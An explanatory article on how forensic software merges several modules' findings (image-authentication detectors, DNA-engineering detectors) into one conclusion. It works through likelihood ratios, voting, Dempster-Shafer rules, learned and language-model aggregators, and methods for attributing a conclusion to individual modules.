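# Using explanations of combined model outputs to direct forensic experts: methods, evidence and risks

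## What does a combined forensic conclusion consist of, and what is there to explain?

Some forensic software runs several analyses on one item and merges their results into a single conclusion. In image authentication, which asks whether a picture accurately represents what it is said to show, one program may read the file's metadata, measure its compression and sensor noise, and run classifiers that recognise AI-generated pictures. The examiner then receives one figure, say 0.87 for "manipulated", and has to decide whether to rely on it. This is hard to judge from the figure alone, because very different results can produce it. Every analysis may have found weak signs of manipulation, or one may have found strong signs while the rest found none. In the second case, the examiner would want to check that one analysis closely before writing a report.

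Each separate analysis is a *module*. The *aggregator* is the rule or model that merges the modules' outputs into a single score, category or probability, called the *combined conclusion*. A module's *contribution* is how far, and in which direction, it moved the combined conclusion. For the hypothesis of manipulation, a noise module that raised the score is a supporting module, and a metadata module that lowered it because the metadata was clean is a contradicting one. A *check* is an examination by the expert to test whether a module's finding holds, such as opening the file in a hex editor to see whether a reported anomaly is there.

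In a "human in the loop" arrangement, the expert decides and the system advises. *Implementation of algorithms in pattern & impression evidence* sets out six levels of automation for disciplines such as fingerprint comparison, from Level 0 (no algorithm) to Level 5 (algorithm only). Up to Level 2, the expert's judgment is the main basis for the conclusion, and any algorithm serves as quality control after the expert has formed an opinion. From Level 3 upwards, the algorithm's output is the main basis. A system that explains its conclusion to guide an examination does not fit neatly into these levels. The expert's judgment remains the basis, as at the lower levels, but she sees the system's conclusion while she is still working. This lets the explanation direct her checks, but it also exposes her to over-trust, which means accepting a wrong output when the available evidence could have revealed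 the error.

### Why one item needs several modules

An edit may leave a trace in one property of a file but not in another. *Best Practices for Image Authentication* (2025), a consensus guideline for examiners from the Scientific Working Group on Digital Evidence (SWGDE), divides the work into analysis of image structure (file format, metadata, the packaging of the file, sensor noise) and image content (compression patterns, lighting, scale, perspective). One of its worked examples shows why an examiner needs both. A laboratory finds nothing suspicious in the metadata of a set of images, since the creation and modification dates agree and no editing software has left a tag. Most of the images show no sign of lossy compression. But a large part of one image contains the 8×8-pixel blocks that JPEG compression leaves behind, and the light source, scale and depth of field in that part are inconsistent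 with the rest of the picture. The analyst concludes that this image appears to be manipulated.

Verdoliva's *Media Forensics and DeepFakes* (2020) gives two reasons for combining tools. A set of tools covers more kinds of forgery than any single tool, and it can detect a given forgery better, since a realistic fake usually requires several modifications and each may leave its own trace.

Different modules also fail under different conditions. Geradts, van Lierop and Kombrink (2026) point out in *Interpol review of forensic image and video analysis, 2022-2025* that anyone can strip or alter metadata. A noise module may look for photo-response non-uniformity, the faint fixed pattern that a camera's sensor leaves on every picture. Modern phones reduce noise and merge several frames into one image, which can introduce artifacts common to many phones of the same model and so produce false matches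 between them. Poor exposure can also cause false matches. The review cites a 2024 result by Flenner and Farid in which dark images gave a false match about once in two hundred comparisons.

Classifiers for AI-generated images tend to become less accurate after ordinary handling of the file. *Learning Continuous Source Responses For Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection* (2026) tested five detectors on 20 collections of images at falling JPEG quality. The balanced accuracy of one detector, GAPL, fell from 91.3% at the highest quality setting to 74.7% at a setting of 30, while the paper's own method still reached 90.4%. In *Déjà VAE* (2026), a single resize and re-save, or a mild blur, lowered the performance of trained detectors by 19 to 27 points. Pictures that reach an examiner through social media have often been processed in these ways. The same image also tends to circulate in several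 near-identical versions, and one detector can score those versions very differently, according to *Quality-Aware Calibration for AI-Generated Image Detection in the Wild* (2026).

Detectors can also fail because they are used outside their scope, regardless of image quality. *Detecting Localized Deepfakes* (2025) reports tests of synthetic-image detectors on real photographs in which only a region had been replaced. Their AUROC, the probability that a detector ranks a randomly chosen altered image above a randomly chosen untouched one, was between 0.57 and 0.68; guessing gives 0.5. Compression lowered these figures by at most 0.02. The detectors had most trouble with small edits and with edits that preserved the scene's lighting and texture.

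Signed records of a file's origin and edits can supply another module, but Microsoft Research's *Media Authenticity Methods in Practice* (2026) describes attacks that make authentic content look synthetic and vice versa.

All this is a reason to use several modules with different blind spots, but adding modules doesn't always help. In *FRAME*, Zhao, Yu and colleagues (2026) averaged the outputs of a whole pool of traditional image-forensic algorithms and got worse results than the best single algorithm on all four of their test sets (an AUROC of 0.574 against 0.612 on the main one). Their learned method, which picks combinations of algorithms to suit each image, reached 0.741 with the same pool. Performance therefore depends heavily on the aggregator's rule for merging outputs.

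### Hypotheses, odds and error rates

A module's finding has evidential value only in relation to competing hypotheses, which forensic guidance calls propositions. For a questioned image SWGDE suggests "the image is authentic" and "the image is not authentic". The hypotheses have to exclude each other. The examiner then asks how probable the finding would be under each, and the ratio of the answers is the *likelihood ratio*:

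likelihood ratio = P(finding, if manipulated) ÷ P(finding, if authentic)

Suppose a compression module finds signs of double saving in 40% of manipulated images and 2% of authentic ones. The likelihood ratio of that finding is 0.40 ÷ 0.02 = 20.

A ratio of 20 does not make manipulation 20 times more likely than authenticity. That depends on the *prior odds*, meaning the odds on manipulation before anyone considered the finding. Multiplying them by the likelihood ratio gives the *posterior odds*:

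posterior odds = likelihood ratio × prior odds

With prior odds of 1 to 100, the finding brings the odds to 20 to 100, a probability of about 17%. With even prior odds, the same finding brings the probability to about 95%. Mistaking the likelihood ratio for the posterior odds is called the transposed conditional, or prosecutor's fallacy. The Forensic Science Regulator's *Forensic science activities* (2026), official guidance for England and Wales, asks experts to warn against this error in their reports, because the broader judgment belongs to the court and depends on all the evidence. *Toward Interpretable Speech Deepfake Detection using Artifact-Specific Experts and Calibrated Detection Scores* (2026) makes the same division between expert and court in its design of a fake-speech detector. The examiner supplies the logarithm of the likelihood ratio, and the court sets the decision threshold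 based on its priors and how serious each kind of error would be.

Without further work, the examiner's 0.87 is neither a likelihood ratio nor a posterior probability. Geradts and colleagues make this point about face-recognition similarity scores, which mean little forensically until someone calibrates them against two sets of known cases, one for each hypothesis. The same applies to an image score. If scores near 0.87 occur for 10% of manipulated test images and 5% of authentic ones, the likelihood ratio is only 2.

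Two rates describe the errors of a system that gives yes-or-no verdicts. *Sensitivity* is the share of true cases that the system detects, so a module that flags 90 of 100 manipulated images has a sensitivity of 90%. *Specificity* is the share of non-cases that it clears. If the same module passes 80 of 100 authentic images, its specificity is 80%. Together, the two rates determine how strongly an alarm supports the conclusion that an image was manipulated. This module raises an alarm for 90% of manipulated images and 20% of authentic ones, so the alarm's likelihood ratio is 90/20, or 4.5.

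A system can have high sensitivity and still be useless. In *Dissecting Agentic Forensics*, Li, Bongini and colleagues (2026) ran seven specialist detectors on 100 manipulated and 100 authentic images from sources that none of the detectors had seen. Under a simple combination rule, an image was labelled "manipulated" if any one detector exceeded its threshold. The rule flagged all 100 manipulated images, but also 93 of the authentic ones. The likelihood ratio of its alarm is thus 1.00 ÷ 0.93, or about 1.08, which barely changes the odds. When OpenAI's GPT-5 instead reached the verdict from the detectors' reports, after another language model had screened out those that did not apply to the image, sensitivity dropped to 86% and specificity rose to 82%. An alarm from that version has a likelihood ratio of about 4.8. On the Regulator's verbal scale, a ratio between 3 and 10 means only that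 the observations are "slightly more probable" under one proposition than the other.

### Three things an explanation may report

An explanation of the 0.87 could answer at least three questions, and it is easy to mistake an answer to one for an answer to another.

An explanation may show which region or feature a single module used, usually as a heat map laid over the photograph. Heat maps can help when only part of the photograph was edited. Boato, Montibeller and colleagues (2025) note in *Don't Guess, Escalate* that heat maps fail to give clear evidence when the traces spread across the whole picture, as in a fully generated image, and that different mapping methods often highlight different regions.

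An explanation may show which modules drove the combined conclusion. Boato and colleagues object that a combined detector's final score is often opaque and reveals little about which cues shaped it. The experiment by Li and colleagues suggests how much the score can hide. Their simple merging rule labelled all 100 manipulated images correctly, but it credited a detector whose declared scope covered the actual manipulation in only 61 of them. The other 39 verdicts were right "only by accident", in the paper's phrase. Suppose a face-swap detector has driven the verdict on a landscape with no people in it. The verdict may be true, but an examiner who learns where it came from will discard that evidence and look for something better, which she could not know to do from the score alone. Module-level explanation is therefore the kind most directly relevant to what an expert should check by hand.

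An explanation may also cover why a finding matters in the case. Signs of double saving suggest that a person or a program saved the file twice. If the witness says the picture came straight off her camera, the finding counts against her account. If she says she forwarded it through a messaging app that recompresses images, both hypotheses predict the finding and its likelihood ratio falls towards 1. Software that analyses only the file cannot take her account into consideration. Proof that an image was edited also does not establish who edited it, and the Regulator's guidance separates questions about the source of a trace from questions about what somebody did. The expert therefore has to supply this part of the explanation.

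### What sets forensic decisions apart

Forensic examiners rarely find out whether their conclusions were right. A conviction is poor confirmation, since the examiner's own report may have helped to produce it. The Regulator's guidance gives "ground truth is unknown" as an example of the limits of casework experience, and recommends proficiency tests with known answers instead. An examiner who has used a system in two hundred cases may therefore have very little idea how often it misled her. Many practitioners also doubt their unaided judgment. *Ctrl+Alt+Deceit* (MacDermott, 2026) surveyed 59 practitioners, academics and others, of whom 22% felt confident that they could detect a deepfake and 71% said their employer had issued no guidance on the subject. The sample was small and academics were the largest group in it, so these figures are only a rough guide to forensic laboratories.

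Both kinds of error can also harm people. A false alarm can discredit a genuine photograph that would have cleared a suspect, while a missed forgery can help convict one. *Abductive Corroboration of Probabilistic AI Models for Forensic Synthetic Media Detection* (2026) adds the "liar's dividend", in which someone tries to cast doubt on genuine evidence against them by claiming that AI made it. Accuracy scores usually count every type of mistake equally, although a court has no reason to do so.

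Finally, the examiner must be able to defend the reasoning to other experts and in court. SWGDE requires independent review by a comparably trained person and advises against reporting numerical probabilities that lack a proper scientific foundation. The Regulator expects an expert to give enough information for other experts to scrutinise the opinion and for effective cross-examination. Alam and Altiparmak (2024) argue in *XAI-CF*, a survey of explainable AI in cyber forensics, that analysts need explanations both to decide how to act on an output and to justify what they did. An examiner who could say only that the software gave 0.87 would struggle under questioning. She must also disclose any disagreement between modules. Under the Regulator's guidance, an expert should make clear in the report when results from different forensic activities contradict one another and are therefore weaker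 together than the strongest of them alone.

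## How are the outputs of several modules merged into one conclusion?

Suppose five modules examine a photograph. A laboratory has already calibrated them on known images, so each finding has a likelihood ratio. The last column gives the logarithm of that ratio, the *weight of evidence*, which is positive for a supporting module and negative for a contradicting one.

| Module | Finding | Likelihood ratio | Weight of evidence (base 10) |
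|---|---|---|---|
| A, noise | Sensor noise differs in one region | 20 | +1.30 |
| B, compression | Signs of an earlier save in that region | 10 | +1.00 |
| C, metadata | Complete and consistent | 0.2 | −0.70 |
| D, AI classifier | Moderately high score | 4 | +0.60 |
| E, provenance | No signed record | 1 | 0 |

These findings can produce a score of 0.67, a probability of 62% or a probability of 17%, depending on the aggregator and its assumptions. The aggregator also limits what an explanation can recover, because some aggregation rules discard information that the examiner would want.

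### Agreement rules and voting

The simplest rules reduce each output to yes or no. A module raises an alarm when its output reaches its threshold, and the software labels the image "manipulated" if at least a fixed number of modules raise one. That number may be one, all five (unanimity) or something in between, such as a majority. If the threshold for every module is a likelihood ratio of 3, then A, B and D raise alarms here, so the image counts as manipulated under a majority rule but not under unanimity.

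Requiring more modules to flag an image lowers sensitivity and raises specificity, sometimes by a lot. If five modules each raise a false alarm on 10% of authentic images, independently of one another, at least one will do so on 41% of authentic images, at least two on 8%, and at least three on fewer than 1%. But if all five always react to the same harmless feature, their false alarms coincide, and the rate stays at 10% however many modules the rule requires.

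An explanation of a vote can be complete, because a list of the votes fully describes how the software reached its verdict. It can also show that the vote was close, since losing any one of A, B and D would remove this majority. But the thresholds have already discarded the strength of each finding, so module A's 20 counts for no more than module D's 4. The metadata and the missing provenance record also count the same, because neither module raised an alarm, even though the metadata are evidence of authenticity and the missing record is not evidence either way.

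A stricter rule requires modules to agree on a particular finding as well as on the verdict. For example, two image modules may both indicate manipulation but respond to different parts of the picture, so a rule could require the regions to overlap.

### GUARDIAN: matching findings in DNA

GUARDIAN, a system for detecting genetic engineering in DNA sequencing data, uses this stricter kind of rule. IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, funded it through its FELIX programme. In *Ensemble Detection of DNA Engineering Signatures*, Adler, Bader and colleagues (2024) assumed that no single method was likely to detect every sign of engineering.

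The system merges the outputs of five modules. Some directly analyze the short DNA fragments that a sequencing machine produces, while others first assemble the fragments into longer stretches. Most modules look both for departures from models of natural DNA and for sequences already known from genetic engineering. Each module outputs the stretches of DNA it flags as suspicious, in a shared data format.

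The software then takes these stretches one at a time and aligns each with those it has already grouped. If a stretch matches a member of a group, it joins that group; otherwise it starts a new one. Short stretches have to match more completely than long ones. GUARDIAN flags the sample if at least one group contains stretches from two or more modules, and it discards every finding that no other module has matched.

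An independent team supplied 100 samples for a blinded test, including bacteria, yeasts, plants, viruses, soil and gut material. Sixty of them contained an inserted sequence. The matching rule detected 37 of the 60, a sensitivity of 0.62, and cleared 38 of the other 40, a specificity of 0.95. When a finding from any one module was enough to flag a sample, specificity was only 0.28, with 29 of the 40 samples without an insert flagged.

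Adler and colleagues also had specialists who did not know the answers review the modules' findings and discard those they judged to be false. This gave a sensitivity of 0.65 and a specificity of 0.80, with two more correct detections and six more false alarms than the matching rule. The review took five days, compared with less than two hours for the rule.

An alarm from the matching rule has a likelihood ratio of about 12, compared with about 3 for one from the expert review. The gap in specificity rests on six samples, so its size is uncertain, but the rule clearly saved time. The result doesn't show how well experts would do with explanations, because the reviewers, four of the paper's authors, judged the modules' findings without any explanation of a combined result. Nobody showed them which findings matched across modules and then asked them to check the rest. GUARDIAN could support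 such an experiment, because its software can write the grouped findings to a spreadsheet for an analyst. The explanation would name the matching stretches of DNA and the modules that reported them, which the analyst could then look up. To be complete, it would also have to list the findings that the rule discarded, which included two modules' correct detections of inserts that no other module found.

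The test also shows how much a module's usefulness depends on the modules it is combined with. Adler and colleagues measured *informedness*, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1. A module no better than chance scores 0. Without review or matching, most modules scored 0.1 or less. Two of the weakest, JHUARDIAN and Targeted Search, raised too many false alarms to be useful alone. After the rule removed their unmatched findings, they became the two best modules, with scores of 0.53 and 0.51, and the whole system reached 0.57. An examiner who had judged these modules by how they performed alone might well have left them out.

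Matching works because modules built in different ways are less likely to make the same mistake, but it does not protect against mistakes they share. Both false alarms came from strains that GUARDIAN's training data probably represented poorly and that contain sequences commonly used in cloning. Several modules rely on the same reference collections of these sequences, so two of them can agree without providing independent evidence.

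The results also fall short of what large-scale screening would need. If one sample in a thousand were engineered, a sample flagged by GUARDIAN would have only about a 1% chance of being engineered. IARPA's targets were 99% specificity and 90% sensitivity, according to Berkeley Lab, which led the testing. The laboratory merged computational models from several of the competing teams and met the specificity target, but sensitivity reached only about 72%, compared with 55% to 70% for the individual models.

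Work since 2024 has continued on single detectors and on the review of their alarms. *Synsor* (2024) presents a detector that does not need to align a sample with reference genomes. In a test on assembled DNA from four sets of natural yeast data, it wrongly labelled 16 of 517 stretches "engineered", an error rate of 3.1%. Each set contained at least three of these false alarms, so a rule that flagged a genome for any one suspicious stretch would have flagged all four. The merging problem therefore arises even with a single module, whenever it gives many outputs for one item.

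The Nucleic Acid Observatory (NAO), a group that monitors wastewater for pathogens, runs a separate system for detecting engineered sequences. NAO (2025) reported that it had processed 892 billion pairs of sequencing reads and sent 413 groups of reads to human reviewers. The system had correctly flagged 43 of these groups, though they were harmless and came mostly from laboratory contamination. Most of the others were false positives. In March 2026 the group, by then called SecureBio Detection (2026), announced that language models now do the first review. The models receive the flagged reads, annotations, written criteria and a sequence-search tool, and they decide the clear cases. This cut the human workload by about 80%. SecureBio Detection did not report how often the models wrongly dismissed a read, and without that figure this arrangement cannot be compared with GUARDIAN's rule or with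 expert review.

### Averages and likelihood ratios

Rules that work with scores keep the strength of each finding. The most obvious is an average. At even prior odds, the five likelihood ratios of the worked example correspond to probabilities of 0.95, 0.91, 0.17, 0.80 and 0.50, which average 0.67. Each module contributes one fifth of its score, so an explanation can give its share exactly.

Averaging treats missing information as evidence. Module E found nothing relevant, but without it the average would be 0.71, so the lack of a provenance record has made the image look more authentic. Averaging also prevents agreement between modules from strengthening a conclusion. Five independent modules that each score 0.8 still average 0.8, although together they are much stronger evidence than one.

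Multiplying likelihood ratios avoids both problems. If the findings are independent under each hypothesis, the combined likelihood ratio is their product:

20 × 10 × 0.2 × 4 × 1 = 160

Module E multiplies the total by 1, leaving it unchanged. With prior odds of 1 to 100, the posterior odds are 160 to 100, a probability of manipulation of about 62%. Equivalently, adding the weights of evidence gives 1.30 + 1.00 − 0.70 + 0.60 + 0 = 2.20, the base-10 logarithm of 160.

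This rule gives the simplest explanation because each module's contribution is its own weight of evidence, which stays the same whichever module the software considers first. The examiner can see that the noise finding matters most and that the metadata offset much of it. She can also work out how the conclusion would change if a check overturned a finding. If the noise anomaly turned out to be an artifact of the phone's processing, its ratio would drop to 1, the total to 8, and the probability to about 7%.

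The rule requires real likelihood ratios, so someone has to calibrate every module on known cases similar to the item in question. It also requires the findings to be independent, and those of image modules often aren't.

### Counting the same evidence twice

Modules A and B reacted to the same region of the photograph. If both reacted because that region went through an extra round of JPEG compression, which left block traces and disturbed the noise, the two findings are largely one piece of evidence measured in two ways.

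Some invented frequencies illustrate how this affects the total. The noise finding occurs in 40% of manipulated images and 2% of authentic ones, a ratio of 20. The compression finding occurs in 50% and 5%, a ratio of 10. If the findings were independent, both would appear together in 20% of manipulated images and 0.1% of authentic ones, which gives the same ratio of 200 as multiplying 20 by 10. But when the laboratory checks its known images, it finds them together in 37.5% of the manipulated images and 1.5% of the authentic ones, so their joint likelihood ratio is 37.5 ÷ 1.5 = 25.

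The correct calculation multiplies the ratio for A by the ratio for B *given that A has already reacted*:

LR(A and B) = LR(A) × LR(B, given A) = 20 × 1.25 = 25

Once the noise module has reacted, the compression module reacts in about 94% of manipulated images and 75% of authentic ones. Its reaction therefore adds very little evidence, and its factor is roughly 1. The new total is 25 × 0.2 × 4 × 1 = 20. With the same prior odds of 1 to 100, the probability of manipulation is about 17%.

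So the image went from "probably manipulated" to "probably authentic" although no module changed its output. The error was counting A and B as independent evidence when both had measured the same thing. This error grows with the number of overlapping modules. Five copies of the noise module, counted separately, would give a combined ratio of 3.2 million. Adding classifiers trained on the same images, or detectors that use the same compression traces, can cause a milder version of this error.

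An explanation that lists modules one by one can hide the error. It would show A and B as the two strongest supporting modules, and an examiner would naturally take them to corroborate each other. The list would accurately reflect the calculation, but the calculation rests on a false assumption. Grouping the two modules under their common cause and reporting a single ratio of 25 would be more useful. It would also direct the examiner to the right question, which is how the region came to be recompressed.

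Dependence between findings can strengthen evidence as well as weaken it. If two findings rarely coincide in authentic images but often do in manipulated ones, their joint likelihood ratio can exceed the product of their separate ratios. The laboratory has to measure the dependence in both cases, and this quickly becomes harder as modules are added. Five yes-or-no modules have 32 possible combinations of outputs, and ten have 1,024. Many combinations will hardly ever occur in a collection of known cases, which is one practical reason to use rules that estimate a few weights instead of the frequency of every combination.

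### Weighted sums and logistic regression

A weighted sum multiplies each module's output by a number that reflects how much it should count, then adds the results. Experts can set the weights, or a program can estimate them from known cases. *Logistic regression* is the standard method for doing the latter when the answer is yes or no:

log-odds of manipulation = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₅x₅

Each x is a module's output, each w is its weight, and b is a constant. The program chooses the weights and b to make the correct answers in the training set as probable as possible, and a fixed formula converts the log-odds into a probability. When the inputs are weights of evidence, with every w equal to 1 and b equal to the logarithm of the prior odds, this is the same as multiplying likelihood ratios. Logistic regression can therefore be seen as a version of that rule which learns from data how much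 to discount each module.

In the worked example, weights of about 0.61 on both A and B would reduce their joint ratio from 200 to the correct 25. But the regression applies the same weights to every image, so it removes double counting on average and can get individual cases wrong. If the noise module reacts to a photograph and the compression module finds no evidence either way, there is no overlap to correct, yet the weighting would still reduce the noise module's ratio from 20 to about 6.

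The constant b also depends on the proportion of manipulated images in the training set, which is often half and is unrelated to the case at hand. To report a likelihood ratio, a laboratory has to subtract the log-odds of that proportion from b. Otherwise, the result includes that proportion as a prior.

An explanation of a logistic regression is easy to compute, since each module's term in the sum is its weight times its output. It is harder to interpret when modules overlap, because different weights can give the same conclusion with different explanations. For this image, a weight of 1.07 on A and 0 on B would also give a joint ratio of 25, but the explanation would then show only A as support instead of both modules. The next section covers how to divide credit fairly between overlapping modules.

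### Dempster–Shafer combination, with room for "unknown"

A probability of 0.5 may mean that the evidence for and against manipulation is balanced, or that there is hardly any evidence. *Dempster–Shafer theory* distinguishes these cases by having each module divide a total of 1 among "manipulated", "authentic" and "unknown", where "unknown" means that the module's finding leaves both possibilities open.

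Suppose a noise module assigns 0.7 to "manipulated" and 0.3 to "unknown", while a metadata module assigns 0.4 to "authentic" and 0.6 to "unknown". Dempster's rule multiplies every assignment of one module by every assignment of the other:

- "manipulated" with "unknown" gives 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42 to "manipulated";
- "unknown" with "authentic" gives 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12 to "authentic";
- "unknown" with "unknown" gives 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18 to "unknown";
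- "manipulated" with "authentic" is a contradiction, worth 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.28.

The rule discards the contradictory 0.28 and divides the remaining values by 0.72 so that they add up to 1 again. The result is 0.58 for "manipulated", 0.17 for "authentic" and 0.25 for "unknown". One can report support for manipulation as a range from 0.58 to 0.83, where the upper limit counts all of the "unknown" value as manipulation.

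*A Framework for Decision Fusion in Image Forensics* (Fontani et al., 2013) applies this theory to image forensics. The framework combines the tools' outputs with any knowledge of how reliable each tool is and information about which traces are compatible. Some forensic traces cannot occur together, so if two tools report such a pair, at least one of them must be wrong. A plain vote would not detect the conflict. A laboratory can add a new tool without retraining the whole system. Fontani and colleagues reported better accuracy than with a trained classifier or a rule that flags an image when any one tool does, especially on images unlike the training data.

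The 0.28 is the most useful by-product for an explanation because it measures how strongly the modules contradict each other, which neither an average nor a product reveals. A laboratory could have the software withhold a verdict when this number is high. Dempster's rule itself discards the number when it rescales, which can produce odd results. In a well-known counterexample from the computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh, adapted here to images, one module assigns 0.99 to "face swap" and another assigns 0.99 to "fully AI-generated". Both assign the remaining 0.01 to "harmless recompression". The rule discards everything on which they differ, so the combined result is "harmless recompression" with certainty, even though both modules gave it a very low value.

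Dempster-Shafer theory does not prevent double counting either. Dempster's rule assumes independent sources, so if the noise module's output enters twice, support for "manipulated" rises from 0.7 to 0.91. The numbers are also harder to defend in court than a likelihood ratio, because someone has to decide how a detector's score translates into 0.7 and 0.3, which leaves them without a clear empirical meaning.

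### Learned aggregators

A person chose the form of each rule described so far. A learned aggregator can learn the form from data, including interactions such as "ignore the noise module if the image is very dark". A *decision tree* applies a series of tests to the modules' outputs, such as whether the compression score exceeds 0.6, and the path through the tests is a readable explanation. A neural network can represent far more complicated combinations but has no such path, so explaining it requires a separate method that estimates each module's contribution. A *gated* network computes a new set of weights for each image. People can read these weights, but the weights don't explain why the network produced those values.

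The flexibility helps only when new cases resemble the training set. In *AgentFoX*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) compared several ways of merging the outputs of four detectors of AI-generated images. The detectors disagreed on 43.1% of the images in seven public collections. One test set consisted of "high-conflict" images, chosen to represent every pattern of right and wrong answers among the detectors equally. The other came from collections meant to resemble images in circulation, including pictures that had been rephotographed or sent through social media.

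| Method | Accuracy, high-conflict images | Accuracy, images as they circulate |
|---|---|---|
| Best of the four detectors | 52.9% | 67.6% |
| Majority vote | 61.8% | 60.8% |
| Average of probabilities | 57.4% | 70.0% |
| Gated network (best learned aggregator) | 69.1% | 62.1% |
| GPT-4o alone | 73.4% | 76.4% |
| AgentFoX | 79.8% | 78.4% |

The gated network beat voting and averaging on the high-conflict images, but on images as they circulate it did worse than a plain average and worse than the best single detector. On the pictures from social media it scored 50.5%, about the same as guessing, while one of the four detectors alone scored 66.3%. The network had learned on clean images which detectors to rely on, and apparently continued to rely on them after compression had damaged the traces they use. Voting and averaging also ranked in opposite order on the two tests, so neither simple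 rule is a safe default.

### Language models that weigh detector reports

AgentFoX replaces the formula with a language model that reads a file of reports. First, OpenAI's GPT-4o describes anything in the picture that looks physically or geometrically wrong. Then the four detectors score the image, and the software calibrates their scores using known images. The software also writes two kinds of profile. One describes each detector's general record, and the other places the image in a group of similar known images and records which detectors performed well on that group. A second language model, Qwen3-32B, reads all this, decides which detectors to rely on, gives a verdict and writes a report, which it compares with the recorded evidence before finishing.

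With both profiles, AgentFoX classified 79.8% of the high-conflict images correctly. Without either, it classified 67.4% correctly, less than GPT-4o achieved alone. A language model or human examiner given conflicting scores, but not the detectors' track records, has little basis for choosing between them. This suggests that an explanation should show how reliable each module is on similar images, as well as how far it moved the score.

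Some of AgentFoX's lead over the older rules comes from GPT-4o, which on its own beat all of those rules on both test sets. Adding the detectors sometimes made the results worse. On the social-media pictures, GPT-4o alone reached 79.2% and AgentFoX 73.2%. Replacing Qwen3-32B with a much smaller model reduced accuracy on the high-conflict images to 60.5%. Yu and colleagues also found cases in which the model overruled small but genuine pixel-level traces because the scene looked convincing. AgentFoX takes about 27 seconds per image, compared with less than two for the detectors alone, but this would hardly matter in casework.

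The report lists the detectors and their scores and gives reasons for its conclusion, so an examiner can check each cited score against the detector's actual output. However, she cannot recompute the conclusion from the report, as she could with a sum or a vote. The report also does not prove that the stated reasons determined the conclusion. Yu and colleagues gave an example of their reports but did not test whether the reasons did so.

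In *REVEAL*, Cao, Mei and colleagues (2025) ran eight specialised detectors for properties such as the frequency spectrum, pixel noise, shadows and perspective over a large collection of images. They used a large language model to turn the results into step-by-step written arguments. They then trained a smaller model on these arguments, rewarding it mainly for correct answers and less for coherent reasoning and agreement with the visual evidence. On their own benchmark, REVEAL reached 95.3% accuracy, compared with 78.4% for a majority vote of the eight detectors, 74.8% for a decision tree and 65.5% for the best single detector.

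This comparison favors the language model, REVEAL, because Cao and colleagues trained it on 58,000 images from the same benchmark but used the eight detectors as their developers had released them. When they retrained an ordinary detector called NPR on the same data, it scored 95.4% without any written reasoning. REVEAL outperformed NPR on images from five newer generators absent from the training data, scoring between 84.7% and 95.0% while NPR scored between 51% and 54%.

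REVEAL is also not an aggregator in the sense used here, because the eight detectors do not run when it evaluates a new image. Its report may describe an abnormal frequency spectrum even though no frequency module has processed that image. To check this, an examiner would have to run a frequency analysis herself.

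## How can a conclusion be traced back to the modules that support or contradict it?

When the modules' findings are independent, the usual methods all give each module's weight of evidence as its contribution. When modules overlap, as the noise and compression modules do in the worked example, the methods give different figures for the same photograph. None of these figures is wrong, because each method measures something slightly different, but an examiner has to know what the software's method measures.

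### A balance sheet of evidence

The simplest explanation lists the weights of evidence in two columns, for and against. The statistician I. J. Good, in *Weight of Evidence* (1985), likens them to weights in the scales of the goddess of justice, with positive ones in one pan and negative ones in the other. The rule for using them is a sum:

prior log-odds + weight of evidence = posterior log-odds

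If the five findings were independent, the weights for manipulation would total 2.90 and those against it 0.70, leaving the 2.20 found earlier. Prior odds of 1 to 100 add their base-10 logarithm, −2.00, to the sum.

The unit of these weights is the *ban*. A tenth of a ban, or deciban, multiplies the odds by about 5/4. Good considers it roughly the smallest weight that people can perceive. The five findings weigh 13, 10, −7, 6 and 0 decibans, which an examiner can add in her head.

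Good also objects to measuring evidence by the change in probability. A rise from 50% to 75% and a rise from 75% to 100% are both 25 points, but the first only triples the odds while the second makes the hypothesis certain.

Medical software adopted the two-column layout early. Suermondt and Cooper (1993), in *An Evaluation of Explanations of Probabilistic Inference*, describe the Glasgow Dyspepsia system, GLADYS, which Spiegelhalter and Knill-Jones presented in 1984. GLADYS explained a diagnosis with a table of the factors that contributed to it and those that conflicted with it.

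Overlapping findings make such a table harder to draw up. Modules A and B have a joint likelihood ratio of 25, so together they weigh 1.40, not the 2.30 that their separate weights add up to. If the software enters A first, A receives 1.30 and B receives the remaining 0.10. If it enters B first, B receives 1.00 and A receives 0.40. The total is the same, but the module entered first appears to matter more, and nothing about the photograph determines the order.

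The weight assigned to a piece of evidence can depend on the order in which the evidence is considered. Lacave and Díez (2002), in *A review of explanation methods for Bayesian networks*, point out this dependence in the "evidence balance sheet" that Almond, Madigan and Mosurski (1997) proposed in *Graphical Explanation in Belief Networks*. It also affects the method that Alvarez-Melis, Kaur and colleagues (2021) present in *From Human Explanation to Model Interpretability*. That method divides a classifier's inputs into groups and weighs each group given the ones before it. The weights always add up to the right total, but a group's weight can change with its place in the sequence.

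### Removing one module at a time

Another approach starts from the full conclusion, removes one module at a time and records the change. Suermondt's program INSITE does this for findings in medical networks. *An Incremental Explanation of Inference in Bayesian Networks for Increasing Model Trustworthiness* (Kyrimi, Mossadegh and colleagues, 2020) builds on INSITE to explain predictions of which injured patients will develop a clotting disorder. The modules don't need to be put in order, because each is judged by how much the conclusion changes when it is removed and everything else is kept.

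For the photograph, the calculation is:

- all five modules: 1.40 − 0.70 + 0.60 + 0 = 1.30
- without A: 1.00 − 0.70 + 0.60 + 0 = 0.90, so A contributes 0.40
- without B: 1.30 − 0.70 + 0.60 + 0 = 1.20, so B contributes 0.10
- without A and B: −0.70 + 0.60 + 0 = −0.10, so the pair contributes 1.40

Removing A and B one at a time lowers the result by a total of 0.50, but removing both together lowers it by 1.40. When only one is missing, the other still supplies most of the evidence they share. If two modules had identical outputs, removing either would change nothing, so the explanation would give both a zero even if the pair had decided the case. B alone would have multiplied the odds by ten, but removal gives it only 0.10, or one deciban, which is at the limit of what Good thinks people can perceive.

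Removal is still the right method for some purposes, such as when an examiner suspects that the noise module has malfunctioned and wants to know whether the conclusion would hold without it. Here, the likelihood ratio would drop from 20 to 8. But removal is a poor guide to which modules support the conclusion. Removing modules in groups as well as individually would reveal the overlap between them, although the number of groups doubles with every module added.

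Software that shortens its explanations can make the problem worse. The method of Kyrimi and colleagues ranks findings by the effect of removing them and lowers a threshold until at least half of the findings appear. With prior odds of 1 to 100, this rule would list A, C and D for the photograph and leave out B, so the examiner would not learn that a second module had reacted to the same region.

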